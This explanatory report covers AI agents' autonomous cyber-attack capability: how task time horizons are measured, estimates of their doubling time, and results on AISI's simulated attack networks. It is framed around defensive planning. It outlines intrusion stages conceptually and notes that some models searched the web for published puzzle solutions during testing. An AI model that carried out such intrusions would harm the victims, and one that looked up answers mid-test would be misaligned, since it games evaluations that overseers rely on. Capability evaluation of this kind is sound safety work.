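# Autonomous cyber operations by AI agents and what longer task horizons mean for defensive planning

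## What is an autonomous cyber operation, and what do defenders need time for?

An autonomous cyber operation is a series of actions on computer networks, in attack or defence, in which software rather than a person chooses the next step. Automation in security is much older than this kind of autonomy. A vulnerability scanner runs the same checks on every machine it can reach, and a worm spreads the same way to each vulnerable machine it finds. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper that grades security software by how much it does unaided, distinguishes AI agents from such tools by their ability to work out an approach, adjust it as they go and handle a broader range of tasks with little instruction.

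An attack on a company takes many steps, so it matters how long software can keep going before it needs a person. Researchers express this as a cyber time horizon, the length of cyber task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

### An intrusion from start to finish

Alder Joinery is a fictional furniture maker with a factory, an office and a print server, which collects documents from staff computers and passes them to the printers. Years ago a technician opened the print server to the internet so that the sales team could print while travelling, and nobody closed it again.

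The intruder begins by choosing targets. It may pick Alder because somebody wants the firm's designs, or only because a search for weakly protected machines found its print server. The intruder then gathers public information, such as staff names, suppliers, and job adverts that mention the software in use. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, argues that AI agents make this research so cheap that a small or mid-sized firm no longer has to be valuable in itself to receive a tailored attack.

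The intruder first gets in through the print server, whose software has a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on it. A password that an employee typed into a fake login page would also have worked. The intruder now has a foothold, which is a low-level account on one unimportant computer.

That account can manage print jobs and little else, so the intruder next needs more privileges. A second flaw, or a password left in a settings file, gives the intruder full control of the print server. Such flaws are easy to underrate because nobody can use them from outside the machine. Koch therefore wants defenders to rank flaws by severity and by "chainability", meaning how readily an attacker can combine a flaw with a foothold obtained some other way.

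The intruder then moves from the print server to other machines. The time between first access and this move is called the breakout time. It matters because defenders have only one computer to clean before the move and an unknown number afterwards. The intruder usually wants a domain administrator account, which controls all the Windows machines in the organisation's domain. With that account, the intruder can copy the designs, lock every file and demand a ransom, or stop the saws. The intruder then chooses whether to stay or leave. A spy hides a way back in and avoids notice, while an extortionist has to announce the attack to get paid.

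An intrusion rarely goes through the stages in order. When a password fails, a machine holds nothing useful, or an alarm closes off a route, the intruder has to go back a stage and remember what they learned. A worm with only one method of attack cannot do this, and until recently only a person could.

### Flaws, exploits and fixes

The weakness in Alder's print server is a vulnerability, and the code that takes advantage of it is an exploit. A patch is the software maker's fix. The remaining terms come from *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on cyber threats. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch, often because the maker does not know about it. Once the maker issues a patch, the flaw becomes a known, or n-day, vulnerability, and attackers have to find systems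 that nobody has updated.

Suppose the maker of the print software publishes a patch on a Monday. The flaw changes from a zero-day to an n-day, but Alder's print server remains as exposed as it was on Sunday until the technician installs the update. This interval is the patch window. It can be more dangerous than the period before the patch, because the announcement makes the flaw public and comparing the old code with the new shows roughly where it is. An attacker no longer has to discover the flaw independently and only has to exploit it before the technician installs the update.

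### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which then writes another command. Koch lists what the loop adds for security purposes: tools such as scanners and browsers, planning that carries over from one step to the next, and actions that change real systems. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, date the shift from static models to agents that act over long tasks to the years after 2020, when researchers connected language models to document retrieval and tools. An attacker mapping Alder's network and a defender looking for that attacker can use the same planning and analysis.

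The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies tools, instructions and memory, and sometimes other agents to share the work. Memory matters because an intrusion produces a lot of text and a model can take in only so much at once. If the scaffold keeps poor notes, the model can end up retrying a password that failed an hour earlier. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) names planning errors and loss of context as the main ways offensive agents fail.

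Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the token budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt. An agent that reaches the cap stops, even if it has nearly finished, so the budget has a large effect on test results. The scaffold does too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, fixes a low cap and a simple scaffold when it measures time horizons, so that it can compare models from different years. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that both choices lead it to understate what the models can do. A test score describes a model with a particular scaffold and budget, and an attacker can use a better scaffold and pay for more tokens.

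### Who makes the decisions

"Autonomous" covers a wide range of arrangements, which are most usefully distinguished by who decides what. Four degrees of autonomy are enough for most purposes.

| Degree of autonomy | Who chooses the steps | What it would look like at Alder Joinery |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that answers questions | A person, who also carries them out | The intruder asks a chatbot what an error message from the print server means |
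| An agent that does single steps | A person, who hands each step to the agent | The intruder tells an agent to list the machines that the print server can reach, then decides where to go |
| An agent that runs a campaign with a few human approvals | The agent, between approvals | The agent works its way through the network and asks before it copies the designs |
| An agent given only an objective | The agent | The intruder asks for the designs and comes back later to collect them |

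Published scales divide autonomy into more levels. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) borrows its six levels from the standard for self-driving cars and describes the top one, where no human intervenes under any conditions, as an aspiration. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unwatched all day on a simple job.

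A group may require human approval for an agent's actions because it prefers to keep control, so a report of such approvals does not show that the agent needed them. An agent's freedom to act alone also does not show that it acts well. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, offers the workable rule of grading a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, and ignoring the model's size, how fluently it writes and how many agents work together.

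The number of approvals is also a poor guide to autonomy. One approval may be a formality, or it may involve most of the judgement in the operation, such as deciding whether Alder was worth attacking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes autonomy levels for security work, instead considers when people are involved. At one level, the machine prepares an action and waits for explicit permission to execute it. At the highest level, people hear about the action afterwards or never.

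*A Survey on Agentic Security* found that most offensive agents in the research literature run without human approval, usually inside sealed test environments, while defensive agents more often require a person's approval at some point. Some of that gap comes from the setting, since mistakes in a test environment do no real damage, but some of it would persist outside the laboratory. If a defensive agent wrongly disconnects a machine and stops Alder's production line, Alder bears the loss, while the damage from an attacker's agent falls on the victim.

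In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. That forecast predates every model released in 2026. It also concerns a demanding standard, close to a complete attacker, meaning a system that is given only an objective and carries an operation through to its effect against a live defence without a person making decisions along the way. Defenders can run short of time well before such a system exists.

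### What defenders need time for

Defenders work against three clocks, and they run at very different speeds.

Patching takes days to weeks. Alder's technician has to learn that the fix exists, check that it does not break the printers, find a time when the server can restart, and do the same for every other system in the building. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shrink it further. A year later it told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI tools find large numbers of flaws. It advised them to fix devices at the edge of the network before working inwards, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* (2026). CSA Singapore likewise asks companies, in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, to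 make sure they have fixed the serious flaws on internet-facing systems. For Alder that means patching the print server, although taking it off the internet would be more sensible.

Once an intruder is inside a network, defenders have minutes to days to contain them. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions, might have to notice that a print server is behaving oddly, decide that the activity is hostile and disconnect the server before the intruder reaches critical systems. The NCSC advises organisations to assume that an attacker has already got in, monitor their networks and keep a strong response plan, according to Digital Watch's summary of its guidance, *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. Some measures give defenders more time even when nobody is watching the network. In *The implications of frontier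 AI models for cyber defence*, NCSC New Zealand recommends dividing networks into segments, so that an intruder who controls the print server cannot move straight to the factory's systems.

Rebuilding defenses means replacing old systems, hiring and training staff, and changing rules and contracts, which takes years. Even prompt patching doesn't remove the need for this work. SC Media reports that the NCSC recommends replacing machines too old to get fixes from their makers, or bringing them back under vendor support. The NCSC also wants makers to change how they build their products. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* mentions memory safety, which means writing software in a way that rules out a common class of errors, and hardware that limits the damage when an error gets through.

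### Why longer autonomous work matters for each clock

An agent's time horizon measures how much human work it can complete without help. It doesn't directly measure how fast the agent works, but it bears on how much time defenders have because long tasks are chains of short ones. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps and any error ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 36% of its attempts (0.95^20), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. This estimate is rough, since real agents can recover from some errors and real defenders may notice a failed step, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can turn an agent that needs supervision into one that mostly does not.

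To turn a published fix into a usable exploit, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps: read the fix, locate the flaw, write the code, test it, and find machines that are still unpatched. If the chain needs an expert throughout, the number of experts an attacker has limits how many flaws it can pursue at once. An agent that completes the chain alone removes much of that limit. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and draft patches, which eventually benefits the software's users, but each new patch adds to the workload of Alder's one technician.

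Autonomous agents make containment harder because they can work without the pauses human intruders take to read results, ask a colleague or sleep. An agent that needs few approvals has few reasons to stop, and one person can run many agents at once. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues observe that agents are already increasing the speed and scale of attacks, and they expect a gap in defenders' ability to detect them. The size of the effect against a defended network is much less certain. AISI's 2026 tests used simulated networks with no defenders, and AISI says its results do not show how these abilities carry over to defended, real-world systems.

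Replacing a factory control system takes as long as it ever did, but attackers' capabilities can change while the work goes on. AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles on the order of months. If it doubled every six months, it would increase 64-fold during a three-year replacement project at Alder. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law, and the real increase could be far lower. Even if task length doubled only once a year, it would increase eightfold, and the description of attackers in a security specification that Alder wrote at the start would be out of date by the time the new system was switched on.

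## How is a cyber time horizon measured, and how fast has it grown?

AISI estimates that task length doubles on the order of months. It used a method that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, developed for software engineering. The method condenses thousands of test results into a length of time, such as 16 minutes. The main cyber estimates all use some version of it and share its assumptions.

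### From timed tasks to a horizon

Researchers start with a set of tasks. Many are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Finding the flag proves success, so software can check the answer. Researchers also need to know how long each task takes a person. The best way to find out is to time experts at work, but that is expensive, so researchers often ask experts for estimates or use competition records.

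Researchers then run each AI model on every task, preferably several times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, though the decline isn't smooth, and the researchers fit a curve to the results.

The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Sean Peters, a software engineer, sets out the basic form in his research note *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. METR's contribution was to use human working time as the measure of difficulty. If t is the time an expert needs and H₅₀ is the model's 50% horizon, the formula becomes:

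P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ H₅₀ − log₂ t)))

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, and the parameter a controls how sharply that chance falls each time the task length doubles. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from four hours to eight. When t equals H₅₀, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half.

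Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a is 0.7. Its chance of completing a two-hour task is about 33%, and its chance on a four-hour task is about 20%. On shorter tasks its chance rises, reaching 80% at about 15 minutes. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of a quarter of an hour, so comparing one group's 50% figure with another group's 80% figure can be badly misleading. The two are related by:

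H₈₀ = H₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/a)

If *a* stays roughly constant from one model to the next, both horizons grow at the same rate. Which horizon matters more depends on the attack. An attacker who can easily retry may accept a 50% chance of success, while one who expects the first failure to raise an alarm needs a much higher chance.

### From horizons to a doubling time

Repeating the exercise for the best model of each period gives a series of horizons with release dates. Researchers fit an exponential curve to it:

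H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. The time to grow from one horizon to another is D multiplied by the number of doublings between them, which is log₂ of their ratio. The formula assumes a constant growth rate.

### AISI's estimates

AISI measures time horizons on its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. The tasks require skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task.

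Its result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was 16 minutes. The figure holds only for tasks that resemble those in the suite.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every 8 months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* appears to give the same estimate and describes it as an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. The report shows the 50% horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

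Part of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 may come from the starting date, because a trend line starting in late 2024 leaves out the slower years that a line starting in early 2023 includes. AISI still treats the change as an acceleration. To check whether a single model was responsible, it left out each model before Claude Mythos Preview in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trend lines. AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a jump in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combined scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025,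 and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. That fits a single unusually strong model somewhat better than a generally faster trend, though two models are too few to settle it.

### How other estimates compare

Peters funded and ran the first of the independent cyber studies himself. He combined five sets of tasks, 552 in total, ranging from terminal commands that take an expert a second or so to a competition puzzle that took the fastest team 25 hours. He tested nine models released between 2019 and mid-2025 and fitted the trend to the seven that were strongest for their time. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take an expert six minutes.

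Peters acknowledged several weaknesses. Each model had one attempt per task, and he estimated most of the human times himself with help from an AI model. The models had almost certainly seen some of the puzzles in training, and he caught several searching the web for published solutions before he restricted their network access. In a later update, he added that all his data on longer tasks came from competition puzzles.

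Peters's estimate of six minutes is hard to reconcile with AISI's figure of over an hour, since both describe 50% horizons in mid-2025. Differences in tasks and limits explain much of the gap. For his hardest set, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each puzzle in an international competition. Elite teams work fast, so using their times makes the tasks count as shorter and lowers the horizon of a model that solves them. He also stopped each model after 15 or 25 tool calls, depending on the task set. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. The doubling time is less affected by errors in task length, because an error that halves the length of every task also halves every horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

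Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, did a larger study in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Lyptus found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached time horizons of about three hours at a 50% success rate. Both models are above Lyptus's two trend lines, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter about the study.

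Peters estimates a doubling time of five months and Lyptus estimates 9.8 months, though both start in 2019. The oldest models probably account for much of the difference. Lyptus gives GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely follow instructions, a horizon of about 30 seconds. Peters's trend line, extended back to the same model, implies well under a second. Defenders don't need to know which GPT-2 figure is right, but the choice changes the slope of the whole trend line. Estimates that start in 2024 are a better guide to the current pace.

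METR's software results are another comparison, since software engineering overlaps with security work. METR first estimated that the software time horizon doubled roughly every seven months. AISI calculates from METR's later data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) uses METR's data to calculate that the 50% horizon has doubled every 129 days, or about 4.2 months, since 2023.

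| Estimate | Tasks | Models counted from | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Cyber | 2019 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
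| METR's data, in AISI | Software | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| METR's data, in Malo and colleagues | Software | 2023 | 50% | 129 days |

The cyber estimates that start in 2024 or later give doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months, which are close to each other and not far from the software figures. This is decent evidence that capability has been doubling about every four to six months. The evidence would be stronger if the estimates were independent, but the groups share METR's method and test many of the same models.

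### A forecast from 16 minutes to eight hours

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon is 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours, a full working day for an expert, would require a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would take about 23 months, until around August 2027. At 8 months per doubling, it would take about 39 months, until the end of 2028.

AISI first reported on Mythos Preview in April 2026, seven months after the release of Sonnet 4.5. At the faster of the two rates, a 16-minute time horizon would have grown to about 45 minutes by then. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

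This does not establish an 80% horizon of eight hours. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 80%, and Mythos Preview's success never fell on the long tasks, so the results cannot locate that point, which may be far beyond 12 hours. Six tasks are also a small sample. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 80% at this length would still solve all six about 26% of the time (0.8^6). Repeating the attempts doesn't help much, because it only shows more precisely how the model does on those six tasks.

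The results are nevertheless very hard to reconcile with an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. With the slope from the earlier example, a model with that horizon would complete an eight-hour task about 27% of the time, and six different ones in a row less than once in a thousand tries. A forecast for spring 2026 based on AISI's February estimate would have been much too low, even though that estimate was already far more aggressive than November's.

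### Human working time and machine time

A time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and a model's own running time can be far shorter or longer. One of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks took a human expert about 12 hours, but GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds for $1.73, according to *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking*. Harder tasks can take models much longer. AISI tested two newer OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. The median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models spent much of that time forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools.

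A time horizon is useful for judging which jobs an attacker can delegate entirely to an agent, whether the agent takes ten minutes or two days. A security operations centre cannot use it to work out how many minutes are available to respond, because no fixed rate converts human hours into machine hours.

### What the token cap hides

A later AISI study shows how much a low token cap can matter. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI compared token use with human working time on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use followed a power law, growing in proportion to human time raised to a fixed power. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. On those round numbers, token use rises faster than human time.

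Any fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure caused by the cap can look like a lack of skill. In AISI's study, about 8% of the cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens and some needed 50 million. The median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million, about 29 times the cap on the narrow suite. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on AISI's earlier simulated networks kept rising with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau.

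Mythos Preview's success on the six long tasks is surprising because AISI's power law suggests that tasks of eight to 12 human hours should need far more than 2.5 million tokens. Either the model needs far fewer tokens than the average behind the power law, or these tasks depend more on a good idea than on sustained work, or both. If the second explanation is right, the tasks are a poor proxy for other work of the same length.

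In Lyptus's results, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million increased its 50% time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent growth rate Lyptus estimated.

The token cap can distort the measured growth rate as well as the time horizons themselves. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap lowers the newest models' measured horizons most and makes growth look slower than it is. Lyptus's researchers also think they are underestimating the rate. AISI cannot fix this by removing the cap on its current suite, because success rates then become too high to calculate a horizon.

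### Few long tasks and few timed experts

AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so the scale is least certain at the long end, which matters most for recent models. Experts vary in speed, and estimates of how long a task would take can be too high or too low.

Errors in estimated task length don't change the doubling time if they affect all tasks by the same factor, but they do if they affect only the long tasks. Suppose successive models' time horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in 14.1 months, which is three doublings of 4.7 months each. If the eight-hour tasks really take an expert four hours, the horizon doubled only twice, and the doubling time is about 7 months. Correcting that one mistake would remove most of the difference between AISI's two estimates. If experts had instead underestimated the long tasks, the true doubling time would be shorter than 4.7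 months.

The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. AISI says that a larger sample of long tasks could raise or lower them, depending on whether models found the added tasks easier or harder than the current ones. To account for part of this uncertainty, AISI recalculates each horizon 1,000 times from random resamples of its tasks and runs. Resampling can measure how much the result depends on individual tasks in the suite, but not how models would do on kinds of task that the suite leaves out.

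### Tidy puzzles and untidy attacks

The formula treats two tasks of equal length as equally difficult, and they often aren't. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that humans finish quickly, and easily complete others that humans find hard. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Oddly, the model then solved all six of the longest tasks in the narrow suite with a much smaller token budget. AISI had access to an improved version of the model by May, which may explain some of the difference. The rest would make sense if the expertise a task demands is separate from the time it takes.

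Capture-the-flag tasks are also better defined than real work, because each has a definite answer and the solver knows that it exists. The intruder at Alder Joinery does not know whether the print server will lead anywhere, and has to decide how long to keep trying, which machines are worth the effort and what to do with a password that might be useful later.

GPT-5.3 Codex performed very differently on the two kinds of work. Lyptus gave it a 50% horizon of about three hours on puzzles. *Model Evaluation*, from the security company Irregular, reports that the model performed strongly on individual tasks but completed no scenario in CyScenarioBench, the company's test of longer operations. The model did worse when a task required prolonged coordination or decisions under time pressure. Its token budget and scaffold may have contributed, but its three-hour horizon on puzzles did not translate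 into three hours' worth of progress through an operation.

This weakness affects the level of the horizon more than the trend. Models have improved on both kinds of work, and newer models have also compromised AISI's simulated networks, which demand sustained planning. A planner can reasonably use the doubling time as evidence that capability is growing quickly, without assuming that an eight-hour horizon covers any eight-hour job in a real company.

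### After the suite ran out of hard tasks

A test can only locate a model's limit if the model sometimes fails. By May 2026 the best models failed almost none of the tasks in the narrow suite, and AISI said some of these models were at the edge of what it could measure. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of work to build and even more to time. To measure a one-week horizon, researchers would need tasks both shorter and longer than a week. Timing three experts on each of 20 two-week tasks would take 120 weeks of skilled labour, and the next doubling of the horizon would take twice as much.

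AISI appears not to have published a new cyber doubling time since May 2026. In July, it tested an open-weight model on 70 narrow tasks under the same 2.5-million-token cap, but reported only success rates and did not convert them into a horizon. Its newest evidence about pace comes from simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reason to doubt that growth has dropped back below the February trend, but going from no successes to all successes on a single network doesn't show whether capability now doubles every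 five months or every two.

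## What have agents managed in simulated networks?

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which researchers can safely try out attacks and defences. In range tests, AISI gives an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves it to work alone over many steps. AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles and later built its own networks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it made the change because the puzzles were unrealistic, fairly simple, and poorly represented the monitoring a real intruder faces.

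### What a range adds to a puzzle

In a simulated network, an agent first has to find out which machines exist and which are worth attacking, whereas a puzzle usually points the solver to the flawed program. The agent then has to keep a plan going for hours. It may not need a password it found in the first hour until the second day, so it depends heavily on its notes.

Different machines may also require different skills, such as web exploitation on one and reverse engineering on the next. An agent that is excellent at one and very poor at the other gets stuck partway through the network, although it would get a respectable average score on a set of separate puzzles.

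An agent's mistakes last longer on a cyber range than in a standalone puzzle, where a misreading makes it fail only that puzzle. If an agent on a range wrongly decides that an account is useless, it will base every later choice on that mistake until it notices and goes back.

For a long time no model finished a range, so researchers would have learned very little from a pass-or-fail score. AISI therefore also counts how many steps an agent completes before it stops.

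### The Last Ones

AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on what AISI calls a small, weakly defended company network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones. The agent surveys the network, exploits weaknesses, steals credentials, moves between machines and reverse-engineers unfamiliar software. AISI built the attack route into the range, so a solution exists.

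The model worked in a simple scaffold, alternating between reasoning in text and running commands, with access to Kali Linux, a standard collection of security tools. In the data the paper reuses, each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens each. The scaffold periodically condensed the record of earlier work to fit the model's context window.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would take 14 hours to complete a 32-step attack. AISI's post of April 2026 estimates 20 hours, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Neither estimate is clearly right, so it is safest to give a range of 14 to 20 hours. The difference is smaller than it looks, because at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months it amounts to about two and a half months of progress.

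AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the range. With 10 million tokens each, the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single run, with a larger token budget, reached step 22.

AISI estimates that the first 22 of the 32 steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole intrusion. The last ten steps would take the other eight hours, so a step count overstates the progress of an agent that stops before them.

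### What a larger token budget buys

Because performance on The Last Ones rose with the logarithm of the token budget, each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps:

S(T) = S₁₀ + g × log₁₀(T / 10 million)

S(T) is the average number of steps with a budget of T tokens, S₁₀ is the average with 10 million tokens, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase. The largest gain that AISI saw between 10 million and 100 million tokens was 59%. If that was Opus 4.6's gain, g is about 5.8 steps and the model would average 15.6 steps with 100 million tokens. That is close to the average of 16 that AISI's April post gave for Opus 4.6, according to AppSec Adventures.

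On these numbers, doubling the budget adds fewer than two steps. A tenfold increase adds about as many steps as 13 months of model development at the average rate between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* notes that an attacker needs no particular skill to get that gain, only a higher spending limit.

A larger token budget alone would not have taken Opus 4.6 to the end of the attack, however. If the trend had continued unchanged, the model would have needed more than 60 billion tokens to average all 32 steps. Progress might also have flattened long before then, since the later steps are slower. Newer models produced the first full solutions.

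### The first full solutions

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, matching the best single run by any of the seven earlier models. Its failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway.

A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, luck alone would produce a gap this large in favour of the newer checkpoint nearly one time in five if the two checkpoints were equally good.

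If the improvement is real, a modest gain in skill could explain it. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one unrepaired error ends the run, an agent that gets through each step 96.3% of the time will complete 30% of its runs, and one that does so 98.4% of the time will complete 60%.

The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, the computer equipment that runs machinery such as pumps, valves and furnaces. It has only seven steps, yet models found it much harder than The Last Ones. The most recent models in the earlier study averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. Step counts are therefore nearly useless for comparing ranges, though they are useful for comparing models on the same range. Progress was also fast, since the best models in February could barely start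 Cooling Tower and a newer model had solved it by May.

### Zero Energy

AISI put a route to the objective in both of these ranges, but not in Zero Energy. It spent five months building that network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The review found no complete path to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, so nobody knew whether a solution existed.

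The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that it has separate Active Directory forests for corporate systems, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an intruder who takes over the corporate systems does not automatically gain the same control over the research systems. The company also uses single sign-on, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, runs protective software on its machines and reserves one workstation for administrators' most sensitive work.

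The models started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, with no domain credentials. They had to recover the password hash of the built-in administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and Windows sometimes accepts this kind in place of the password, so an intruder who has it can often use the account. AISI told the models the objective but gave no hints about how to reach it.

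| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its slowest took nearly 59 hours, so completion time can vary elevenfold even for a model that always succeeds.

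The costs are based on OpenAI's public prices on 17 November and exclude the cost of the computers that hosted the network and the system that monitored the models, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*. Both models cost roughly $10 per hour of work, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper overall because it finished sooner.

If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate on this network is above about 78%. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on other networks.

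AISI had not seen models test hypotheses and build tools in this way on its earlier ranges, where recognising a known kind of weakness and applying a known technique could be enough. On Zero Energy, the Astra models combined what they had learned on different systems and drew on protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography.

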